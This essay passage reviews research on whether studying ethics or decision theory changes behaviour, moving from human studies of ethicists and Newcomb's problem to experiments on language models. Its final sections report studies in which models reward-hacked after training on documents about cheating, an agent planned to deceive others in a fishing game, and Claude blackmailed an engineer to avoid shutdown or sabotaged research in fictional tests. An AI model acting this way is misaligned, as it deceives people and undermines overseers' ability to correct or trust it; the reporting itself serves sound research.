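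The voting result may not even count in the ethicists' favour. They voted no more often than anyone else, so their principles don't seem to have made them vote more. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that the simplest explanation is that ethicists' voting habits shape their principles, so those who vote a lot are more likely to conclude that voting is important.

### Missing books and unpaid fees

In other studies, Schwitzgebel and his colleagues looked for good behaviour among ethicists in many settings where they could count it. In one case, which resembles the social dilemmas that economists study, the American Philosophical Association could not make conference speakers pay the registration fee, so any of them could free ride. Between 2006 and 2008, 74 percent of the participants in ethics sessions paid, compared with 76 percent in other sessions. Audiences at ethics sessions also talked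 during presentations and left litter about as often as other audiences.

Ethicists seem to be worse than other philosophers at returning library books. Among obscure philosophy books that were off the shelf at leading academic libraries, 8.5 percent of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest. The researchers chose obscure titles because mostly specialists would borrow them, but students borrow them too, and the researchers don't know who kept the books.

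Schwitzgebel and Rust then pooled 17 measures, comparing ethicists with other philosophers. Ethicists fell short of the norm in 20.8 percent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 percent. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. That is narrow, but more than half of the observations come from emails and behaviour at conferences, so the result is strong evidence that ethicists aren't generally more considerate in small matters, and much weaker evidence about how they act on the questions they write books on.

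Until then, all the research had come from one group. Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on the vast majority of issues, and that ethicists held more lenient views on some.

Vegetarianism was the exception, as German-speaking ethicists judged eating meat more harshly than other professors did and reported eating less of it. About 30 percent of these ethicists said they ate none, close to the American figure. But the German-speaking and American samples differed from each other more than ethicists differed from other professors within either sample, so where and when people live may affect their diet more than their speciality does. The diets were also self-reported, and ethicists who condemn eating meat have an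 obvious reason to understate how much they eat.

Hou, Ding and Yu's *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2022) again found no significant difference on most issues between ethicists and other professors, this time in mainland China. Vegetarianism was again an exception, as was paying membership fees. Ethicists had stricter views on both, and their reported behaviour matched those views. But only 8 percent of the professors contacted replied, and ethicists were almost three times as likely to reply as the others, so the ethicists who replied may not have been typical.

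### Why ethicists might behave like their colleagues

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, consider five explanations and decline to choose between them.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that people mostly act on intuition and emotion, then come up with reasons afterwards. On this view, ethicists behave like everyone else but are better at defending what they do. This fits the voting results, but it fits the results on meat much less well, because people who invent principles to excuse their behaviour are unlikely to choose principles that condemn it.

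Studying ethics may also change behaviour only on the particular questions a philosopher works on. An expert on animal rights, for example, might give up meat but ring her mother no more often than anyone else does. In support of this, 3 percent of people at sessions on environmental ethics left litter, compared with 12 percent at other sessions. However, only 67 people attended the environmental sessions, and tidy people may be more likely to become environmental ethicists. In the survey, philosophers who worked on applied ethics behaved no better overall than those who worked on more abstract questions.

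Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that much moral thinking is about what we can get away with, rather than what would be best. Someone lying on the sofa while her husband washes up knows that it would be better to help, but she is wondering whether she can get away with staying there. If she thinks carefully and decides that she must get up about as often as she decides that she needn't, her reasoning could help her avoid real wrongs without making her behave better on average. This is difficult to test, because philosophers don't agree on which lapses are permissible. But speakers who don't pay a conference's registration fee have few good excuses, and ethicists were no more likely to pay it than other philosophers.

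Ethicists could also have started out behaving worse than average. People with weaker moral intuitions may be drawn to ethics because they have to work out what others find obvious, and their studies may then bring them up to average. There is no direct evidence that future ethicists have weaker moral intuitions, and it would be quite a coincidence if the effects of selection and training cancelled out on voting, emails and conference fees alike.

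Finally, moral reasoning may do as much harm as good. It might persuade a philosopher to vote one day and to keep a library book the next. If it made some ethicists better and others worse, ethicists should differ from one another more than other professors do. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for this and found the same spread in all three groups, both in voting and in an overall score for behaviour. The good and bad effects could still cancel out within each person.

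### Judgements that depend on the order of the questions

Rust and Schwitzgebel cite *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an experiment by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, as support for Haidt's view. The experiment tested whether philosophers' training makes their judgements more stable, using examples many of them teach.

In one pair of examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them in the first example by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the second by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. Some philosophers defend this distinction with the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it.

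Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the examples. People who read about pushing the man first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, presumably because they had just condemned one killing and wanted to be consistent. The order affected philosophers about as much as other people. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end. Some of them seem to have accepted or rejected the doctrine of double effect to fit judgements that a different order would have changed.

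In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a problem about risk. Suppose a disease will kill 600 people unless you act. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. But if the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, many more people choose the second, even though the outcomes are the same.

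No theory of rational choice allows a preference to depend on whether the same outcome is described by how many people live or how many die. Philosophers were swayed by the wording as much as other academics were. Making them wait and think about other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effect, and those who said they had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it were no less susceptible.

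These experiments show that someone can know about a bias, perhaps even lecture on it, and still have it. Similarly, people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment broke axioms that they had chosen less than an hour before. But the experiments on philosophers measured only what people said about invented cases, so they don't show that philosophers ignore their principles in daily life.

### A class on eating meat

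Comparing professors cannot show how studying ethics changes people, because the professors chose their field long ago. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment with students, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* Singer is a philosopher well known for arguing against eating animals.

The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the control group.

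The researchers used 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants to see what 495 of the students bought. The table shows the percentage of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| | Before the class | After the class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied eating meat | 52 | 45 | −7 |
| Studied charity | 52 | 52 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 7 percentage points. The students were buying their own lunch with no researcher watching, so this is better evidence of what people actually choose than a survey or a game. Some of them may have eaten more meat elsewhere, which the receipts would not show.

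Reading philosophy may not have caused the change. A commenter on a blog post about the study, Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, pointed out that videos in favour of vegetarianism are often graphic and upsetting. If the video put students off meat, the result would be weak evidence that arguments change behaviour.

The same three researchers tested this in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time 730 students read and discussed an article against eating meat, but only half of them saw a video with footage of factory farms. The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the video made no difference. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 percent, while it did not change in a comparison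 group of 226 students who had not taken the lesson. The fall may have been larger among those who saw the video. So the argument seems to be enough to change students' opinions, but it is less clear how much it changes what they buy without the video.

The effect of such lessons can last. In a randomised trial that the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* in 2023, college students who heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health chose meat about 5.6 percentage points less often, and kept this up for three years. The talk wasn't a philosophy lesson, though, and concern for one's own health is a different motive from concern for animals.

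The students' results are compatible with the survey of professors, since the fall of 7 points is about the same size as the 8-point gap between ethicists and professors outside philosophy at their last dinner. Schwitzgebel and Rust could not distinguish that gap from chance because they had only one dinner from each person. An effect of similar size was detectable in the student study because it used thousands of receipts from before and after the class.

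Unlike most economics courses, the lesson on meat also gave students an argument for stopping one particular behavior, and they had a chance to act on it every lunchtime.

### One box or two

Newcomb's problem is one of the choices philosophers have studied most closely. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking one. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about it in their 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys of the profession. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The others were undecided, didn't know the problem well enough to answer, or gave some other response.

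| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2009 | 21 | 31 |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 26 | 61 |
| All philosophers, 2020 | 31 | 39 |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 21 | 71 |

Far more people picked a side in 2020 than in 2009, so the rows are easiest to compare if we leave out those who didn't. Among philosophers who picked a side, 60 percent were two-boxers in 2009 and 56 percent in 2020. Among specialists who did, the share went from 70 to 77 percent, but each survey included only a few dozen specialists, so their apparent move towards two-boxing could be chance.

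People who know causal decision theory best are clearly more likely to accept its answer, two-boxing. That may be because they have studied the arguments, or because students who find two-boxing obvious are more likely to enjoy the subject and stay in it. Economists have the same difficulty separating the effects of selection and training in their own students.

The surveys also record only stated choices. Philosophers answered "one box" or "two boxes" with nothing at stake, and some may have answered what they thought was rational while others answered what they would actually do. The experiments that used real money tested students and online volunteers, so these studies don't show whether a philosopher who defends two-boxing in print would take both boxes with a million dollars at stake.

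### Real boxes

In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 students a version of Newcomb's problem at the end of a series of computer games played for points worth money. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. Shafir and Tversky told the students that a program had studied their earlier choices and predicted this one. Supposedly, 92 percent of the earlier players who took only the uncertain box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

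On these figures, an evidential decision theorist expects 230 points from taking one box (0.92 × 250) and 62.5 from taking both (20 + 0.17 × 250). A causal decision theorist still takes both, because the program has already made its prediction. Sixty-five percent of the students took one box.

The earlier games in the session included prisoner's dilemmas. Students usually chose without knowing what the other player had done, but sometimes they found out first. Three percent cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16 percent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know.

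This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle. A student who would defect whichever choice the other player had made should also defect without knowing that choice, just as Savage's businessman should buy the property without waiting for the election result. Evidential decision theory may offer a defence, since her own choice is evidence about the other player's choice only until she learns what the other player chose. Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people often don't think through what they would do in each case, and sometimes act as if they could influence something that has already happened, even though they know they can't.

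Naito and Shirado's experiments with the $1 and $3 boxes also included control groups. In the first of the four studies, 41 percent of people told about an AI predictor took one box, compared with 26 percent of those told that a random wheel had decided what was in it. In the second study, about 44 percent took one box with the AI and 15 percent with a random device.

Both theories recommend taking both boxes when a random device fills them, so people in the control groups who took one box must have done so out of confusion, a taste for gambling or some reason that neither theory recognises. If they would have taken one box with an AI too, only the difference between the groups is evidence that people responded to the prediction. That difference was 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second.

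Even that response wasn't always evidential reasoning. One participant expected the AI to predict that she would play it safe and take both boxes, so she took only the uncertain box to surprise it. If she was right about the prediction, the AI had left that box empty and she would have won nothing. One-boxers also didn't rate the AI's accuracy noticeably higher than two-boxers did, although accuracy is decisive in evidential decision theory.

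In the third study, 303 people made hypothetical choices in everyday situations with the same structure, such as whether to accept an interview with a second company when the first has already made its decision by predicting whether you would. They made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 37 percent of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 27 percent when an AI had, and 11 percent when there was no prediction. So people seem to treat a prediction as a reason for their choice even in everyday situations, and even when the predictor isn't an AI.

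The final study let people learn from experience over five rounds. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, anyone who took only one got nothing. One-boxing became less common, but 31 percent of participants still took one box in the last round. When the AI always predicted that they would take one box, one-boxing didn't decline, even though participants who took both boxes got $4 and those who took one got $3.

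Comparing the specialists with Shafir and Tversky's students doesn't show that training turns one-boxers into two-boxers. Most of Naito and Shirado's participants also took both boxes, and presumably few of them had ever studied decision theory. The amounts and the predictor's record also differed. An evidential decision theorist takes one box if the predictor is right more than 54 percent of the time with Shafir and Tversky's amounts, or more than two-thirds of the time with Naito and Shirado's.

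### Changing the amounts

Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers, observed in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that many one-boxers change their minds if the certain $1,000 becomes $900,000, and many two-boxers change theirs if it becomes $1. Yet with a very accurate predictor, an evidential decision theorist should still take one box when the certain amount is $900,000, and a causal decision theorist should always take both, even for an extra dollar.

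Nozick concluded that few people have complete confidence in either theory. He proposed that they should give some weight to each. Let $w$ be the weight on evidential decision theory and $1-w$ the weight on causal decision theory, and let $T$ be the certain amount. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is better by $980{,}000 - T$ on the evidential calculation and worse by $T$ on the causal one. The weighted advantage of one-boxing is

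$$w(980{,}000 - T) - (1-w)T = 980{,}000\,w - T$$

so you should take one box if $w$ is greater than $T/980{,}000$.

| Certain amount | Take one box if the weight on EDT is more than |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $900,000 | 92% |

Giving some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory can explain the switching that Nozick noticed. But there is no agreed way to set the weights, and a convinced causal decision theorist would see no reason to give evidential decision theory any weight.

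It also suggests that persuading someone of a theory may not change her choice. A student might begin a decision theory course torn equally between the two theories and end it giving causal decision theory a weight of 95 percent. In a survey, she would probably defend two-boxing. But if she followed Nozick's proposal, she would still take one box in the standard problem, as she would have before the course, because the remaining 5 percent is fifty times the weight needed for one-boxing.

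## Telling a language model which rule to follow

Most specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but leading language models nearly always say they would take one. Results on DTBench suggest this isn't because the models misunderstand the theories. DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which a choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy has done. It grew out of *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and others published in 2024.

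Of the 537 questions, 407 test understanding and have correct answers. An invented example is "What does causal decision theory recommend in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself?" The correct answer is to defect, whether or not causal decision theory is right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, random guessing would score 40 percent on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported a score of 98 percent for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answering any questions that Fable 5 refused. The best models could therefore pass an exam on CDT and EDT, but that doesn't show which theory they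 would follow.

### One box, but not always cooperation

For the 2025 post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blogger asked nine models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine said they would one-box, although Mistral Small did so only after the blogger insisted on an answer. The models may have learned this answer from their training text. The online rationalist community has written a great deal about the problem, and in a 2013 survey of its members, 63 percent favoured one box and 7 percent two.

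An informal test in early 2026 got the same answer from seven newer models. The tester then asked whether they would change their minds if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Two of them switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, evidential decision theory now recommends both boxes too:

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}001 \approx 991$$

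$$V(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 2{,}001 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1{,}010$$

xAI's Grok 4 worked out roughly these figures and still chose one box. A model could defend that choice by assuming a nearly perfect predictor, right more than 99.95 percent of the time, but Grok's own figures favoured taking both. So a model that endorses one-boxing isn't necessarily applying EDT.

The 2025 blogger also ran a small pilot with the twin prisoner's dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating for the same reason it recommends one-boxing. Cooperation seemed less popular than one-boxing. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models more carefully. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and sampled ten choices at each level.

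When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent, where the case for cooperating is strongest. GPT-4o, which had endorsed one-boxing in the 2025 test, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

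The six models' written reasoning fits EDT fairly well. They mostly reasoned about getting the best payoff for themselves, and as the similarity score rose, they more often argued that players who think alike will choose alike. But Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave no number, which tells a player very little about what the other will do. These models may have treated the mere mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate, much as the students at Santa Clara may have treated a text about game theory as advice.

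### Treating a harmless threat as a harmful one

Kundu and colleagues gave the models information about the other player but did not tell them which rule to follow. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave models a rule they were unlikely to follow by default.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the agent withdraws from the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, Bob's reputation suffers. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from the things he cares about. He tells the agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of making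 the agent withdraw. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

The plan works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often. This makes it easy to measure whether a model follows the rule. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled 20 answers to each. They then estimated

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[(p_S^{\text{burn}} - p_S^{\text{ordinary}})^2\right]$$

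where $p_S^{\text{ordinary}}$ is how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat in scenario $S$ before it had a surrogate goal, and $p_S^{\text{burn}}$ is how often it gave in to the money-burning threat afterwards. If a model gave in 40 percent of the time before and 43 percent afterwards, that scenario would contribute 0.03², or about 0.001. A perfect score is zero.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals, told the model to adopt one, and gave examples of the different kinds of threat. Another method used three separate prompts. With the first, the model decided whether a scenario contained a money-burning threat. If it did, the second told the model to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one. The third asked for a response to the rewritten scenario, without mentioning surrogate goals. Another method was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on examples that answered money-burning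 threats the same way as ordinary threats.

The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 other scenarios in which the model could save money from burning but nobody was making a threat. For instance, an agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The last column of the table gives the approximate change in how often models acted to save the money.

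| | Match between responses to the two threats | Change when there was no threat (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 |
| Three separate prompts | Good | 1 to 5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Best, by a small margin | About 9 |

The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which it was not supposed to change. With this prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on standard ability tests, mostly because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. The other methods had little or no effect on ordinary threats or test scores.

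The prompt may have undermined its own instruction, because explaining the surrogate goal meant stating that burning the money wouldn't hurt the user, which is a good reason not to give in to the threat. Oesterheld and colleagues anticipated this problem, which is partly why they split the task into three separate prompts. The system as a whole then follows the rule, even though the model never sees it when making the final decision. This is a practical solution for Bob, but it doesn't show that a model can adopt an unusual goal when asked.

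These results also come from old models. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, and newer models might follow the simple prompt more faithfully. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the researchers set aside its results with the three separate prompts.

### Right reasoning, wrong action

An instruction can fail because the model misunderstands the rule. Some models in the surrogate-goal experiments took "burning money" to mean wasting it, until the researchers clarified the prompt. A model may also understand the rule but misapply it, for example by making an arithmetic mistake or overlooking a threat. Or it may apply the rule correctly in its reasoning and then do something else. A clearer prompt should help with misunderstandings, and a calculator with arithmetic, but neither is much use when the model doesn't act on its own correct answer.

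Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this last failure with a gambling game. A player has 50 turns to press buttons that pay out different amounts on average, and must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A well-known rule for this is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In its standard form, the player gives each button $a$ the score

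$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

and presses the button with the highest score. Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. Suppose a player has pressed a red button ten times, for an average of 0.5, and a blue one once, for 0.3. Red scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and blue scores 0.3 + 2.19 = 2.49, so the rule is to press blue.

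Schmied and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button in 87 percent of its rationales. When the rationale was correct, the model pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time (64 percent in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. It both identified the right button and pressed it on only about 18 percent of turns.

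The model seems to have struggled mainly to try unfamiliar buttons. In another version of the game, the researchers made sure that every button was tried at the start, and Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the UCB rule. Gemma 2 is fairly small by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues did not test the leading models of the time. They found that reinforcement learning made smaller Gemma models explore more.

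One possible explanation is that a model's written reasoning has little influence on what it does, but *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal in a small maze. When the researchers interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, it usually switched to that move. It did so in 62.5 percent of cases even when it had been at least 95 percent likely to make a different move. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

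Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure how far the model's moves departed from its own beliefs and preferences. They trained small programs called probes to estimate from the model's internal activity where it "thought" it was in the maze. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The gap between belief and action was then

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}[g(s_a)]$$

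where $a$ is the move the model made, $s_a$ is the position that move leads to, and $g$ is the estimated value of that position. The averages allow for uncertainty about where the model took itself to be. If $R$ is zero, no other move looked better given the model's estimated beliefs and preferences.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, though some of the larger gap before reasoning may reflect poor estimates of what the model valued. Those estimates correctly predicted only 29 percent of moves before reasoning, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four directions, and 45 percent afterwards.

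The study's clearest examples of a gap between the model's answers and its actions are only three cases, in which the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its path and still tried to walk into it. The researchers asked about the wall in a separate query, so the model may not have considered the wall when it chose the move. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than the button game, where the correct answer and the wrong action were in the same response.

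### Reasoning about values and giving advice

People often ask models for advice on problems where several values conflict, unlike the button and maze tasks, which have a best move. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested whether reasoning first helps models give advice that fits the values they endorse. They collected 4,941 requests for advice. For each one, a model rated whether a good adviser should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote a reply, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning.

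Other language models identified the values in each reply, and the researchers scored how well these matched the model's ratings. A score of 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for 500 of the requests:

| | Immediate reply | After reasoning | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
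| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models and slightly better in the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply.

Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, but leaving a value out of a reply isn't always a failure to act on it. Someone who considers whether a friend should put her career first, then decides to talk only about the friend's health, may have deliberated well. The scoring also compares the reply with ratings the model gave before it reasoned about the problem, so it's hard to tell whether the model changed its mind or failed to follow through.

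Correcting the final reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. A system that checked and rewrote GPT-4o's immediate replies raised their score from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting only the reasoning raised the score for replies written after reasoning from 0.432 to 0.444. The system found missing values with the same method the researchers used to score the results, so the large improvement may come partly from fitting the replies to the scoring method. But human judges who did not know which replies had been rewritten chose the rewritten ones 65 to 68 percent of the time when they had a preference.

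### Does a hypothetical answer count as a choice?

Experiments on people use real money to distinguish what they do from what they say they would do, but a language model has no money to gain or lose. It produces only words or commands, whether it is answering "one box" or running a company's bank account. The 2025 blogger wondered how testimony could differ from action for such a system.

An output can reasonably count as a practised choice if something carries it out. If Bob's agent writes "give in" and his software then closes the local branch, the choice has consequences for Bob, even though the model gains nothing. The models' answers to Newcomb's problem are stated choices on this definition, since nobody filled any boxes. The responses to threats in the surrogate-goal experiments are also stated choices, because the businesses were fictional. A program carried out the moves in the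 maze and the button game, so they count as practised choices, but only barely, because nothing outside the games depended on them.

A hypothetical answer may still be a better guide to behaviour for a model than for a person. A person can answer the same question differently when she knows the money is real. A model can't make that distinction unless something in its input reveals it. Given exactly the same input, it will produce each answer with the same probability, whether or not a program will carry the answer out.

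In practice, the input is rarely the same. A question about Newcomb's problem looks like a philosophy puzzle, and a model may answer it the way people do in discussions of philosophy. An agent that manages a business might instead receive a threat in a long series of emails, with nothing to suggest that decision theory is relevant. To test whether this matters, researchers could ask a model how it would respond to a threat, then email the same threat to an agent running a simulated company. The simulation would have to be convincing, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

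## Training language models on texts that describe a way of acting

Researchers can train a model on thousands of articles about a principle or a pattern of behaviour, instead of telling it which rule to follow. This is the closest thing to a lecture course, because the articles discuss the behaviour without giving the model practice questions. The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which another language model writes the articles.

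### From a claim to a trained model

Researchers start with a claim they want the model to learn, such as "Claude never cheats on its tasks". They describe a fictional world in which the claim is true and break the description into key facts. A language model then writes documents based on each fact, such as news stories, podcast transcripts and research papers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers generated 75 types of document for each fact, 40 ideas for each type, and between one and ten documents for each idea, which allows up to 30,000 documents per fact.

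Next, the researchers train the target model to predict each word of these documents from the words before it, as in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Many researchers then add a short round of training on conversations, because a model just trained on thousands of articles may write an article when it should answer a question. Finally, the researchers test the model on tasks that don't mention the documents.

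Slocum, Minder and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that this method often, but not always, gives a model genuine beliefs, by which they roughly mean that the model answers and reasons as if a claim from its training texts were true, even under pressure. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), beliefs from training documents withstood challenges better than beliefs from a prompt.

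### Reading about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a language model on documents about reward hacking makes the model more likely to do it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by rewriting the test that checks the code.

Researchers at Anthropic trained copies of several pretrained models, each on one of two sets of documents. One set described Claude as driven to maximise its reward and often cheating, while the other described it as doing what users wanted and never cheating. Neither set included examples of cheating. The models then wrote out their reasoning before doing tasks that encouraged minor cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone. The table shows percentages of responses for two of the models.

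| Documents | Cheating, XL model | Cheating, Haiku | Reasoning about reward, XL model | Reasoning about reward, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude often cheats | 9.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude never cheats | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Training on texts about a Claude that cheats nearly doubled cheating in both models, and training on texts about an honest Claude reduced it slightly. But one other model did not cheat more after training on the texts about cheating, and the smallest model, which had trouble staying on task, did not cheat less after training on the texts about honesty.

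The XL model also reasoned about reward more often after training on documents that said Claude never cheats. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward. The model seems to have learned to reason about reward as well as not to cheat for it.

### Reading about other people

Economics courses mostly describe how other people behave. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that also describe other people's behavior, in this case that of AI chatbot users. Each copy got one of four sets of about 12,000 documents. The sets covered the same tasks but differed in the users' motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals, or simply finishing the task.

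When documents describing users as exploitative made up only 1 percent of the training text, the model endorsed that description 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone. Models trained only on such documents also reported less trust in people in general.

The researchers then had the models play a trust game with $10, in which the other player received three times what the model sent and could return some of it. If the other player had returned very little in ten earlier games, models that had read about exploiters sent $0.08 on average, while models that had read about helpers sent about $4.30. But when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, the models that had read about exploiters sent $7.19. These models seem to have become wary of people rather than of losing money.

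The models' choices depended on more than the return they expected. In games with a chatbot user who had been generous ten times before, both groups of models expected to get about $15 back if they sent all $10. A player who wanted only money and expected that return should send everything. The models that had read about helpers sent about $8.60, while those that had read about exploiters sent $3.70. A second model, OLMo 3.1, expected slightly more back from strangers after reading about exploiters than after reading about helpers, but sent them less ($1.10 compared with $3.40).

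Kumar and colleagues also tested a social dilemma in which five agents fish from a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month double, up to 100 tons, so the lake lasts if each agent takes 10 tons a month. Five agents without the document training sustained the lake for a full year in all five runs. When one agent had been trained on documents about exploiters, the lake collapsed within the year in all 15 runs. That agent took an average of about 23 tons in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. The result was the same when the researchers rewrote the documents to avoid describing how AI systems behave.

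Training on texts about *homo economicus* may not have the same effect, because the exploiters in these documents do things like misleading funders and undermining rivals, which economics textbooks don't present as normal behaviour. The documents about people pursuing their own legitimate goals are much more like a textbook. Models trained on those documents suspected bad intentions behind at most 2 percent of harmless requests, compared with 78 percent for models trained on the documents about exploiters. But the trust games did not include these models, so we don't know whether training on descriptions of ordinary self-interest makes a model less cooperative.

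### Reasons and examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of trying to correct a fault in Anthropic's own models: showing a model what to do, explaining why, and doing both. In tests where Claude played an AI agent in a fictional company, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

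| Further training | Misbehaved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about values | About 3 |
| Examples of advice to users with ethical dilemmas of their own | 0 to 1 |

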